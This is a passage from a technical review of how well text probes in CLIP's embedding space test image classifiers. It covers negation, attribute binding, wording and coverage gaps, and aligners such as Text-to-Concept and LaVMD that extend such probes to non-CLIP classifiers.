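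Fine-tuning CLIP on captions with negation raised its accuracy on NegBench's questions about MS-COCO photographs from 39.2% to 54.4%, which is still far from reliable. An existing classifier head may also not work with the fine-tuned image encoder.

For Waterbirds, the tester can write "a landbird in a forest", but this doesn't work when the attribute is an absence. The collapsed-lung detectors described earlier, for example, fail on patients without a chest drain. The encoder might give "a collapsed lung with no chest drain" the embedding of a picture with a drain, and the head would appear to work. Not mentioning the drain isn't the same as saying there is none, especially if most training images of collapsed lungs show one. Medical encoders also have this weakness. When Alhamoud and colleagues introduced negation into questions about chest X-rays, the accuracy of two medical models fell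 by 15.8% and 33.2%.

A tester can catch the worst cases without images by comparing text embeddings. If "a landbird, not on water" is closer to "a landbird on water" than to "a landbird in a forest", the negated phrase is unsuitable as a probe.

### Which attribute belongs to which object

A bag-of-words model uses the words in a sentence but ignores their order, so it represents "a red car beside a white van" and "a white car beside a red van" identically. Connecting each attribute to the right object is called binding.

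*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested binding on real photographs. The model had to choose between a correct caption, such as "the crouched cat and the open door", and one with the attributes swapped. CLIP was right in 62% of 28,748 cases, where guessing would give 50%. In a similar test, the wrong caption swapped the two things being related, so "the horse is eating the grass" became "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP averaged 61% for verbs and 56% for spatial relations.

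When they shuffled the words of captions, most models still matched captions to images almost as well as before. Their explanation is that few captions in an ordinary batch contain the same words in a different order, so a model can do well in contrastive training without learning much about word order.

Some of the swapped captions in that test are absurd, and a model could reject them without using the picture. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by using computer-drawn cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. With one object in the picture, CLIP picked the right description out of five in 92% of cases. With two objects, accuracy fell to 31%. For a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere, the options were "red cube", which is correct, "red sphere", "yellow cube" and two random wrong descriptions. A model that recognised every colour and shape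 but could not tell which colour went with which shape could rule out the two random descriptions and guess among the other three. It would be right a third of the time, which is close to CLIP's result.

In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) found that a defect in the text encoder does not explain why CLIP confuses which colour belongs to which object. They trained linear classifiers to name the colour of a given object in scenes with two objects, using either image embeddings or text embeddings. On combinations of colour and shape absent from the training data, the classifiers were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for text. Yet on the same kind of scene, CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped only 58% of the time. Both embeddings contain the information about which colour belongs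 to which object, but they encode it differently.

For a text probe, this is nearly as bad as if the information were missing. Ignoring its starting weights, a head trained by gradient descent is a weighted sum of image embeddings, $w=\sum_i a_i x_i$. Its scores for a sentence and the swapped version differ by

$$w\cdot(y-y')=\sum_i a_i\,(x_i\cdot y-x_i\cdot y')$$

The term in brackets compares how well the two sentences match image $i$, which is what the caption tests measure. If the better match is correct no more often than chance, the sum is weak evidence of how the head classifies the corresponding photographs. A tester could find no difference between the two sentences about the car and the van, even if the head recognises only red cars.

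The weights of classifiers trained on images and those trained on text pointed in very different directions, with a cosine similarity of only 0.09 to 0.20 on three datasets. Koishigarina and colleagues then trained a single matrix to transform the text embeddings, using swapped captions as wrong answers. This raised the similarity to between 0.65 and 0.78, and caption accuracy on the coloured shapes from 58% to 95%.

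Such a matrix would suit testers well because it doesn't change the image encoder or the head. But it slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary single-object classification, and it may not work on other kinds of images. The 95% comes from training and testing on similar scenes. After training on MS-COCO, the matrix raised accuracy on Yuksekgonul and colleagues' attribute test only from 63% to 69%.

Newer encoders bind better but still poorly. Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026), in *Auto-Comp*, tested 20 models on generated images of everyday objects, asking each to tell the correct caption from versions with the colours swapped. These are results for objects in realistic scenes:

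| | Two objects | Three objects |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 61.2% | 17.4% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 75.1% | 20.1% |
| People | 94.5% | 94.5% |

Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, used a stricter test in which a model must correctly match two nearly identical images with two captions, in both directions. Two versions of SigLIP 2 succeeded in fewer than 5% of cases. Guessing would succeed in 16.7%, according to *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), and the models presumably did worse because the same caption often scored higher for both images. On another set of tests in the same paper, SigLIP 2 reached 23.4%.

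When Miranda and colleagues cut the images into regions and matched phrases such as "black cat" to individual regions, the two SigLIP 2 models succeeded in 48% and 56% of cases without any retraining. A text probe can't benefit from this, because the head under test receives one vector for the whole image. They also found that training a small network on top of the whole-image and whole-sentence embeddings did not improve binding. This seems to conflict with the success of a single matrix on the coloured shapes, but Miranda and colleagues tested on scenes unlike those in the training data.

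Better training may reduce the problem in future encoders. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports a training method that uses no deliberately altered captions and achieves better binding than earlier methods. *Long Story Short* (2025) finds that skills with long captions and with composition tend to reinforce each other, and that SigLIP does comparatively well on both.

The Waterbirds probes need very little binding. "A photo of a gull in the forest" has one bird and one place, so a bag-of-words model could represent it well enough. Binding errors are more likely when a probe gives several objects their own attributes, as in "a blond woman beside a man with black hair". Until encoders improve, testers should vary one object at a time and keep the rest of the sentence simple.

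### Objects and attributes

Text embeddings may also respond less to attributes than to objects. Schrodi and colleagues, who trace this bias to what captions usually mention, measure it by comparing similarities. Let $s_o^+$ be the average similarity between embeddings of inputs that share object $o$, and $s_o^-$ the average similarity between inputs with different objects. With $s_a^+$ and $s_a^-$ defined in the same way for attributes, the measure is

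$$\text{MOAD}=\frac{1}{2|O|}\sum_{o\in O}(s_o^+-s_o^-)-\frac{1}{2|A|}\sum_{a\in A}(s_a^+-s_a^-)$$

where $O$ is the set of objects and $A$ the set of attributes. A positive value means that objects affect the similarities more than attributes do. Most of the 98 models tested had positive values, although the bias was smaller in models trained on more data.

A strong bias did not make a model worse at recognising attributes, and models that were good at recognising objects tended to be good at attributes too. This makes sense for a linear classifier, which can give a large weight to a direction in which the embeddings vary little. For text probes, the main concern is the difference in bias between the two encoders, discussed earlier.

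Attributes are more of a problem when someone uses words to interpret a classifier, as BEE does. *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?* (2022) describes classifiers that recognize combinations of one object and one attribute from CLIP's scores for single words. The test was whether the classifiers' largest weights fell on the right words, which happened for 68.5% of objects but only 34.3% of attributes. With the true labels as inputs instead, both figures were above 99%. For bird species, which have many attributes each, 37.6% of the largest weights were on the right attributes.

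Recent models do much better on simple attributes. Sbrolli and colleagues tested whether the largest SigLIP 2 model could identify a single object's colour from 20 options and its kind from 250. On a white background, it got 91.7% of the colours and 98.0% of the objects right, and in realistic scenes about 85% of each. So there is little sign that objects crowd out colour in this model. Colour is an easy case, though, because caption writers mention it more readily than, say, whether a bird is wet.

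### How much the wording matters

Zhang and colleagues tried several wordings when they compared text scores with accuracy on images. In the plainest version, a FairFace probe just listed the attributes in the form "{age adjective}, {race}, {gender}." They then rewrote the list as "a photo of a {race} {age adjective} {gender}." and finally put the phrase into the 80 CLIP templates. The table shows the Spearman correlation with accuracy on images, using the probability of the correct class as the text score each time:

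| Wording | Waterbirds | FairFace | dSpritesV |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Fluent phrase | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Fluent phrase in 80 templates | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

On FairFace, the rewrite turned a nearly useless ranking into a fairly good one. The classifier and the attributes were the same, so the wording alone caused the list's low score. It is unclear which part of the rewrite helped, since it removed the commas, reordered the words and added "a photo of a" all at once. On dSpritesV, where the rewrite changed only the commas, the correlation barely changed.

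The 80 templates added almost nothing to the fluent phrase, and they can't correct a badly chosen word that appears in all of them. For example, Zhang and colleagues described children aged three to nine in FairFace as "little", which could also mean short, so the sentence may not describe the same people as the image slice it is supposed to represent.

They had images to compare with, so they could see that the fluent phrases were better. A tester without images can only write several sensible versions of a phrase and check whether they rank the slices alike. The ranking isn't reliable if the versions disagree, and it could still be wrong when they agree, because "a landbird, not on water" and "a landbird that is not on the water" are likely to fail in the same way.

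### Properties that are hard to put into words

Zhang and colleagues name texture and object orientation as low-level properties that are difficult to describe. Lighting and sensor noise are also difficult to describe. A sentence can call a photograph "dark" or "grainy", but it can't easily specify how dark or how grainy, and a classifier may work at one level and fail at the next. Web captions also rarely mention these properties, so contrastive training gives the text encoder few examples of what the words look like in images.

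The models connect words for position to images poorly, even though position is easy to describe. When Sbrolli and colleagues placed two objects on a white background, the largest SigLIP 2 model distinguished correct from swapped descriptions, such as "a chair on top of a table" and "a table on top of a chair", in only 57% of cases, against 50% for guessing. In realistic scenes it reached 76%, perhaps because the surroundings provided more clues.

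Sizes and quantities also look difficult. Even with Miranda and colleagues' region matching, their largest SigLIP 2 model solved only 18% of the cases with swapped sizes and 20% of those with swapped quantities, compared with 96% for colours. The method may cause some of these failures, since cropping and enlarging a region hides the object's original size.

Testers don't need text for several of these properties. They can darken, blur or rotate existing photographs, or add noise to them, and run the results through the image encoder. This gives them exact control over the strength of the change and also exposes failures in the image encoder, which text probes bypass. Sentences are more useful for changes that are hard to make to an existing photograph, such as moving a gull from the beach to a forest.

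### Attributes that nobody lists

Even for the simple shapes in dSpritesV, the attribute list included colour, size and shape but left out position. If the head had failed on every shape in the lower left corner, none of the 36 combinations would have revealed it.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison with software testing is a fair reply up to a point, since people test software even when their test cases are incomplete. But programmers can measure which lines of code their tests have run, and they often have a specification that lists what the program should do. Someone testing a classifier with a list of attributes has neither, so if they find no failures, they can't tell whether the classifier is good or the list is too short.

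Each yes-or-no attribute added to the list doubles the number of combinations. Ten more would turn the 800 Waterbirds combinations into 819,200, or about 65 million sentences with the 80 templates. A computer can encode that many, but if 1% of the combinations had misleading scores, the tester would have to sort through more than 8,000 false leads. It is more practical to vary one attribute at a time and combine only those that seem to matter.

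Language models can help with the other part of the problem, which is coming up with attributes to test. They can draw on facts such as that ducks swim and that doctors treat collapsed lungs with drains, so they are likely to suggest correlations that come from how the world works. They are much less likely to suggest correlations that come from accidents of data collection. Suppose one hospital's scanner prints a small mark in the corner of each X-ray, and that hospital treats the sickest patients. A classifier could learn to rely on the mark, but a language model given only the names of the diseases has no information that points to it.

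The candidates a language model suggests also depend on the question. It would probably not mention firefighters if asked what might confuse a peafowl classifier, but it probably would if asked what usually appears next to a fire truck. For a classifier with many classes, a tester should therefore collect the typical surroundings of every class and try them with the other classes. BEE's captions are another source of candidates, though a captioning model could also miss the scanner's mark. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* compares different sources of attributes.

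With some unlabelled photographs, a tester could estimate how much a list leaves out. The idea is to predict the head's score for each photograph from the photograph's similarity to the $K$ listed phrases, with text embeddings $t_1,\dots,t_K$:

$$w\cdot x\approx\beta_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\,(t_k\cdot x)$$

If the best fit explains 70% of the variation in the scores, the other 30% comes from something the phrases don't capture. This check only works if there are far fewer phrases than embedding dimensions. In a space with 512 dimensions, 512 linearly independent phrases fit any linear head perfectly, even if none of them describes what the head relies on. The tester would also have to look at the photographs with the largest errors to find out what is missing, and might then notice the mark in the corner.

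## Do text probes work on classifiers not built on CLIP?

Most image classifiers in use have no text encoder. A ResNet trained on labelled photographs turns a picture into a feature vector and applies a head to it, but it can't turn a sentence into a vector of the same kind. To test such a classifier with sentences, researchers learn a map, called an aligner, between its feature space and CLIP's joint space. Text probes can then find some of the classifier's known weaknesses. But the aligner adds errors, and there is very little evidence on how well the probes work for contexts missing from the photographs used to train the aligner.

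### Two directions for an aligner

Fitting an aligner takes only unlabelled photographs. Each photograph goes through both image encoders, which gives a feature vector $z_i$ from the classifier and an image embedding $x_i$ from CLIP. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, predict CLIP's embedding from the classifier's features. They use an affine map, meaning a matrix $M$ plus an offset $d$, and fit it by least squares on ImageNet's training images:

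$$\min_{M,d}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|Mz_i+d-x_i\|^2$$

*Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger*, which introduces a method called LaVMD, goes the other way. It predicts the classifier's features from CLIP's embedding with a map $T$, a small neural network with one or two hidden layers:

$$\min_{T}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|T(x_i)-z_i\|$$

A tester who maps the classifier's features into CLIP's space can compare the sentence "in a tree" with the mapped features of photographs, but can't run the sentence through the classifier's head. That requires an aligner $T$ that maps CLIP's space into the classifier's. The tester can then feed the mapped text embedding $T(y)$ to the original head, which gives class $c$ the score $w_c\cdot T(y)+b_c$. This is the same kind of text probe as in DrML, with the aligner added between the text embedding and the head.

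For a photograph and a matching sentence, the two scores now differ for two reasons:

$$w_c\cdot z-w_c\cdot T(y)=w_c\cdot\big(z-T(x)\big)+w_c\cdot\big(T(x)-T(y)\big)$$

The first term on the right is the aligner's error on the photograph, and the second is the modality gap that remains after alignment. If $T$ is linear and is trained with squared error and a penalty on large weights, the objective has the same form as in the theorem behind DrML, except that the targets are the classifier's features instead of class labels. Training should then lead $T$ to remove a constant gap, which reduces the second term, but nothing comparable limits the first.

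The difference in dimensions between CLIP and the classifier also matters. The CLIP version that Moayeri and colleagues used has 512 dimensions, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. A linear map from CLIP can reach only a 512-dimensional subspace of the ResNet's feature space, so it can't reproduce anything the classifier's head picks up outside that subspace. Moayeri and colleagues found that alignment from CLIP to other models worked less well than alignment to CLIP, which they attribute mainly to the difference in dimensions. They also got worse results when they mapped text embeddings into the other model's space, as a text probe must.

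### Describing a classifier's features in words

Moayeri and colleagues measured alignment in two ways. The first is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target features that the map predicts, which was above 0.6 for many pairs of models. The second is retained accuracy. They encode photographs with one model, map the features into a second model's space, apply the second model's head, and divide the resulting accuracy by the second model's normal accuracy. Many models retained most of CLIP's accuracy, although CLIP had learned from captions and the others only from ImageNet.

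The mapped features can also replace CLIP's image embeddings in a zero-shot classifier. On a task with 17 broad categories of ImageNet animals, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy. Most models did barely better than chance at reading digits, a task on which CLIP also struggles. They did much better on textures, shapes and colours, and most beat CLIP on colours. But the colour test had only one plain patch for each of 11 colours, so a single mistake lowers accuracy by nine percentage points. When Moayeri and colleagues used a ResNet-50's mapped features to detect attributes in photographs, colours were among the least reliably detected, and parts such as wheels or wings were the most reliably detected.

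The same tool can describe how two datasets differ. ImageNet classifiers do poorly on ObjectNet, a test set of household objects that people photographed in their homes. Moayeri and colleagues passed ImageNet and ObjectNet through a ResNet-50 and measured each photograph's similarity to the word "indoors". The similarities were clearly higher for ObjectNet. This describes the shift correctly, but they already knew about it when they chose the word. The result doesn't show that being indoors causes the errors, because ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in other ways and the comparison didn't use the head.

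Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, make a related objection. When people use Text-to-Concept to explain a single prediction, it describes what is visible in the picture, which may not be what the classifier relied on. In one example, it explains the prediction "cat" with the word "cushions". Their own method, TEXTER, works as follows:

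1. Find the six features that contributed most to the predicted class.
2. Generate an artificial image that activates those features strongly.
3. Pass this image through the classifier's encoder and the same kind of affine aligner.
4. Choose the closest phrases from a list of about 130 that a language model and a vision-language model wrote for the class.

For transformers, TEXTER first uses a sparse autoencoder to separate the features. With the autoencoder, a vision transformer assigned 99% of the artificial images to the class they came from, compared with 11% without it.

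Yamauchi and colleagues compared explanations by measuring how well the chosen phrases matched the artificial images. For a ResNet-50, the score was 0.205 for random phrases, 0.207 for Text-to-Concept and 0.227 for TEXTER. This measure favours TEXTER because TEXTER made the images. A fairer test hides or reveals the parts of the original photograph that a phrase refers to and tracks the class score. When the test started with only those parts visible, the ResNet-50 results were 0.482 for random phrases, 0.481 for Text-to-Concept and 0.490 for TEXTER (higher is better). So similarity to mapped features is weak evidence of the reasons for a prediction, and TEXTER improves on it only modestly for this model. The improvement was larger for some other models, such as a ResNet-50 trained without labels, where TEXTER scored 0.549 and random phrases 0.508.

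Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, object to using CLIP at all. They argue that aligners like Text-to-Concept's import CLIP's biases, such as its tendency to be misled by writing in a picture, and throw away the classifier's own predictions. They instead train a small network that maps the classifier's features into the space of an ordinary text encoder. There, the similarities to the class names have to reproduce the class probabilities $o_c$ that the original classifier gave:

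$$-\sum_c o_c\log\frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here $s_c$ is the cosine similarity between the mapped features and the name of class $c$. Across more than 40 classifiers, this changed accuracy by only about 0.2 points on average.

Matching the predictions is an advantage, but it only ties the map to class names. The position of every other word depends on the text encoder. Sammani and colleagues also predict classes from concepts, with weights equal to the similarity between each concept and each class name. Those weights come entirely from text, so they are the same for every classifier with the same classes. The weight between "snow" and "wolf", for example, is the same whether or not a classifier relies on snow to recognise wolves.

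### Sentences through the classifier's own head

LaVMD keeps the original head, so it can test a rule the head has learned. The experiments used ResNet-18 classifiers fine-tuned on three datasets with planted correlations. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 40.0%. On CelebA, the task was to tell blond from dark hair. Only 1% of the training photographs showed blond men, and accuracy on blond men was 35.6%. NICO++ has six broad classes, such as mammals, plants and land vehicles, photographed in six contexts, such as rock, grass and water. Each class appeared in one particular context 95% of the time. Accuracy was 86.7% on the usual combinations of class and context and 75.1% on the others.

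DrML needs a list of attributes from a person. LaVMD asks a language model (Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters) to write image descriptions for the task, and a keyword program picks out candidate words. Each word goes into sentences such as "a photo of {attribute} and {class}", with 80 wordings. The score for attribute $a$ and class $c$ is the error gap:

$$\Delta(c,a)=\mathrm{err}(c,a)-\mathrm{err}(c)$$

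Here $\mathrm{err}(c,a)$ is the share of those sentences that the classifier gets wrong, and $\mathrm{err}(c)$ is the same share for sentences that name only the class. For example, if the classifier gets 60 of 80 sentences about waterbirds and forests wrong but only 10 of 80 about waterbirds alone, the error gap for "forest" is $0.75-0.125=0.625$. Subtracting $\mathrm{err}(c)$ doesn't change the ranking within a class, but it adjusts for differences in difficulty when comparing classes.

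The words with the highest error gaps reflected the planted weaknesses. They included "man" and "beard" for blond hair, and water for landbirds. "Sky" also appeared for landbirds, which is plausible because sky can look like water. But the list for blond hair also included "blue" and "grin", and some words on the Waterbirds list made no sense, so a person had to filter the results. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* suggests that the aligner hadn't captured the classifier's features well enough, or that CLIP had embedded some words badly.

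### What precision at 10 measures

The main evaluation measures precision at 10. For each attribute that marks a truly weak group within a class, CLIP ranks the class's test images by their similarity to each word on the method's list. A word's score is the share of its top ten images that have the attribute, and only the best word's score counts. LaVMD's list could include 36 words per class.

| Method | Classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
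|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure directions | ResNet-50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Domino | ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| FACTS | ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| LaVMD | ResNet-18 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The first three methods need labelled images. Failure directions trains a linear classifier to separate correct predictions from errors, and FACTS strengthens the bias of the classifier being diagnosed before looking for clusters. LaVMD performs nearly as well as FACTS without labelled images, although the two methods were tested on different classifiers.

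A high precision at 10 means that at least one word on the list picks out images of the right group. It doesn't show that the classifier fails on those images, because CLIP ranks them without using the classifier. The score also doesn't penalise noise, since 35 useless words don't lower it if the 36th is good.

High scores on this measure are also easier to get by chance than they look. On the Waterbirds test set, half of each class appears on each background, so a single random ranking would score 0.5 on average. But if each of 36 words gave a random ranking, the best would score about 0.82. A score of 0.95 is much less impressive compared with 0.82 than with 0.5. The NICO++ result is harder to get by chance because there are six contexts.

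In another experiment, researchers gradually removed waterbirds on land and landbirds on water from the Waterbirds validation set. Domino's score fell from 1.0 to 0.95 when these made up 10% of the images, and to 0.75 when there were none. LaVMD stayed at 0.95 throughout because it doesn't use the validation images. The experiment shows that Domino depends on having examples of failures in the validation set, and avoiding this dependence is the main reason to want text probes. But LaVMD's aligner was trained on the Waterbirds training images, which still included both rare groups.

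A more relevant test compared the error gaps with accuracy on real photographs. For two classes, it measured the classifier's accuracy on the test images closest to each of the three words with the highest error gaps and the three with the lowest. Accuracy tended to be lower on images near the words with high error gaps, but this wasn't true for all of those words. With so few words, the test gives only a rough idea of how many warnings are false.

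*Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* also compares three sources of words on NICO++, again by precision at 10:

| Source of candidate words | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words | 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions of images | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Language model | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Frequent words in Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Captions worked best at every length, which suggests that a tester who has unlabelled photographs should caption them. On average, the language model did only slightly better than common Wikipedia words, which were unrelated to the task. This small difference may be due as much to the measure as to the language model.

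### Repairing the head through an aligner

LaVMD can also continue training the classifier's last layer on sentences, as DrML does. The table compares this with three ways of training the layer on validation images. The balanced sample contains equal numbers of images from each group. The figures are worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and CelebA, and accuracy on the unusual combinations for NICO++.

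| Training of the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 40.0% | 35.6% | 75.1% |
| Text only | 73.7% | 81.6% | 77.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on images | 81.3% | 85.5% | 73.7% |
| Group DRO on images | 77.9% | 86.7% | 77.6% |
| Balanced sample of images | 81.2% | 77.8% | 69.9% |

The sentences clearly affect the classifier's head in a way that carries over to photographs. Park and colleagues, whose TLDR method also maps from CLIP to another classifier, conclude that text can replace images outside the joint space too. But images worked better than text on Waterbirds, and on CelebA the text-only repair lowered average accuracy from 95.7% to 85.4%, about twice the loss from ordinary fine-tuning.

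The repair also used images. For each method, the researchers kept the version of the head that was most accurate on images from the worst group or the unusual combinations. Someone with only sentences would have to guess when to stop training.

### Is a linear map enough?

Text-to-Concept and LaVMD appear to disagree about how complicated an aligner has to be. Moayeri and colleagues found that an affine map works surprisingly well. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, had reached a similar conclusion with language models: a single linear projection was enough for a frozen language model to caption pictures and answer questions about them. In LaVMD's experiments, however, the linear map failed badly. The table shows how far accuracy on sentences was from the original classifier's accuracy on photographs, in percentage points, averaged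 over the groups:

| Aligner | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean-centred | 40.3 | 29.3 | 64.8 |
| One hidden layer | 5.2 | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| One hidden layer, mean-centred | 6.4 | 21.7 | 19.9 |
| Two hidden layers | 10.6 | 20.4 | 27.3 |
| Two hidden layers, mean-centred | 11.3 | 3.6 | 21.2 |

The linear result on NICO++ is about as bad as possible. A program that always predicted the same one of the six classes would be off by about 68 points.

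*Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* concludes that a linear map can't align the two feature spaces. The table doesn't establish that, because the input was text, and a linear map might reproduce the classifier's features well for photographs but still work badly on sentences. The paper measures the error on photographs alone, but only for an aligner with two hidden layers, where it was 5.4 points on Waterbirds, 4.7 on CelebA and 8.2 on NICO++.

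Dimension doesn't explain the failure either. LaVMD used a CLIP version with 1,024 dimensions and a ResNet-18 with 512 features, so the linear map had more inputs than outputs. The difference in classifiers may explain part of it. Moayeri and colleagues aligned general-purpose ImageNet models, while LaVMD's classifiers had been fine-tuned on a narrow task, which can distort the features in ways a linear map from CLIP doesn't capture. Training details could also matter. Moayeri and colleagues found it crucial to rescale the features before fitting, because some models' features vary very little.

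The two results are compatible if a linear map can carry the broad content of photographs into CLIP's space but not sentences out of it to a specialised head. On this evidence, a small network is the safer choice for text probes. But the best design differed between datasets, and mean centring slightly increased the error in four of the six comparisons. On CelebA, the right combination cut the error from about 20 points to under four, but finding it required photographs with class and group labels, which the tester hopes to do without.

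### Does the aligner carry over the classifier's faults?

A good aligner for diagnosis has to reproduce the classifier's mistakes, but the usual measures of alignment don't test this. Retained accuracy can even rise when the aligner loses those mistakes. When Moayeri and colleagues mapped the features of supervised vision transformers into other models' spaces, the other models' heads were more accurate on the mapped features than on their own, so some of those models' mistakes had disappeared in the mapping.

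Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, call a map into CLIP's space a faithful alignment if the mapped features equal CLIP's own embedding for every possible image. The affine map they fitted from a ResNet-18 to CLIP on RIVAL10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, had an $R^2$ of 0.786 but wasn't faithful. In one example, the ResNet misclassified a plane as a ship. CLIP recognised the plane, but a zero-shot classifier on the mapped features also classified it as a ship.

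This imperfection is useful to a tester because the ResNet's mistake survived the mapping. If the alignment had been perfect, the mapped features would have been CLIP's own, and the tester would have learned about CLIP instead of the ResNet. Text probes need a mapping in the other direction, into the classifier's feature space. A perfect aligner would be ideal there, since $T(x)$ would equal the classifier's features on every photograph, including those it gets wrong.

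In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used such examples to locate faults. The ResNet-18 misclassified 163 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of them correctly. For each of these 145, they blamed the ResNet's head if a zero-shot classifier also got the right answer from the mapped features, and its encoder otherwise. This gave 84 head errors and 61 encoder errors. An aligner that didn't preserve the encoder's faults could therefore hide a large share of this classifier's mistakes.

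Hu and colleagues tested the method by deliberately damaging the network. After they randomised some weights throughout the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. After they damaged the head, it attributed 101 to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. But when they damaged only one block inside the encoder, it wrongly attributed 3,064 of 4,247 errors to the head. The aligner's mistakes can also look like encoder errors, so the split between 84 and 61 is only approximate.

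Mangal and colleagues also tried to check a classifier without relying on individual test images. One of their rules is that whenever the ResNet predicts "truck", its mapped features should be more similar to "wheels" than to "ears". The ResNet's head and the aligner are both linear, so a solver can search a whole region of feature space for a counterexample in seconds. For phrases with unit-length text embeddings $t_1$ ("wheels") and $t_2$ ("ears"), it looks for a vector $z$ in the region with

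$$w_{\text{truck}}\cdot z+b_{\text{truck}}\ \ge\ w_k\cdot z+b_k\ \text{ for all classes } k,\qquad t_2\cdot(Mz+d)>t_1\cdot(Mz+d)$$

In principle, this covers contexts that nobody has photographed, but Mangal and colleagues could prove such rules only for small regions, and the regions with no violations contained a single image each. Many counterexamples came from parts of the region that don't correspond to real pictures. The proofs also take the aligner as given, so they don't show whether it is accurate in a new context.

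An aligner can fail in a new context even if it fits every training photograph perfectly. Suppose CLIP represents a picture by two numbers: 0.5 or −0.5 for waterbird or landbird, and 0.5 or −0.5 for water or land. The classifier has a single feature, which mostly depends on the background:

$$z=0.2\times\text{bird}+1\times\text{background}$$

It answers "waterbird" if $z$ is positive. A waterbird in a forest gives $0.1-0.5=-0.4$, so the classifier gets it wrong. Now fit a linear aligner on photographs in which every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. The two numbers are always equal, so any pair of weights that adds up to 1.2 fits perfectly. A penalty on large weights selects 0.6 for each. For the waterbird in the forest, the aligner then predicts

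$$0.6\times 0.5+0.6\times(-0.5)=0$$

and the clear mistake has become a tie. If CLIP represented birds more strongly than backgrounds, the penalised aligner would lean towards the bird, and the probe would report that the classifier gets waterbirds in forests right. CLIP's bias towards objects makes this a realistic concern.

Fitting the aligner on more varied photographs helps. The photographs don't need labels, and they don't have to show the missing combination. In this example, pictures of empty forests and lakes would be enough to separate the effect of the background from that of the bird. But a real classifier may respond to a background differently when a bird is in front of it, so varied photographs don't guarantee a good fit.

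Moayeri and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, because they show that an aligner can extend to objects it hasn't seen, at least in the same style of photograph. With another ImageNet model as the target, an aligner fitted on about a third of ImageNet's classes worked nearly as well across all classes as one fitted on all of them. About a fifth of the training images was also enough if they came from every class. The training objective also affects how well an aligner generalizes. When they trained aligners directly to classify ImageNet images, zero-shot accuracy rose by about 5% on similar tasks but fell by about 11% on unrelated ones such as textures and hair colour. Those aligners kept what separates the classes but lost some of the other attributes, which a tester wants to vary.

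These experiments measured whether mapped features gave correct answers. LaVMD's comparison on photographs, with errors of 5 to 8 points, is closer to what a tester needs because it measured whether the aligned version matched the classifier's accuracy in each group. But its training data included the rare groups, though in some cases they made up only 1% of the images. Yamauchi and colleagues warn that TEXTER may also become unreliable if the aligner doesn't suit the new images.

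A tester can use unlabelled photographs to measure how quickly the aligner deteriorates outside the data it was fitted on. One way is to fit the aligner without any photographs that contain snow, then pass the snow photographs through both the classifier and the aligned version and count how often their predictions agree. The tester would then repeat this for several other contexts. This doesn't test the last step, from photographs to sentences, which also requires captions.
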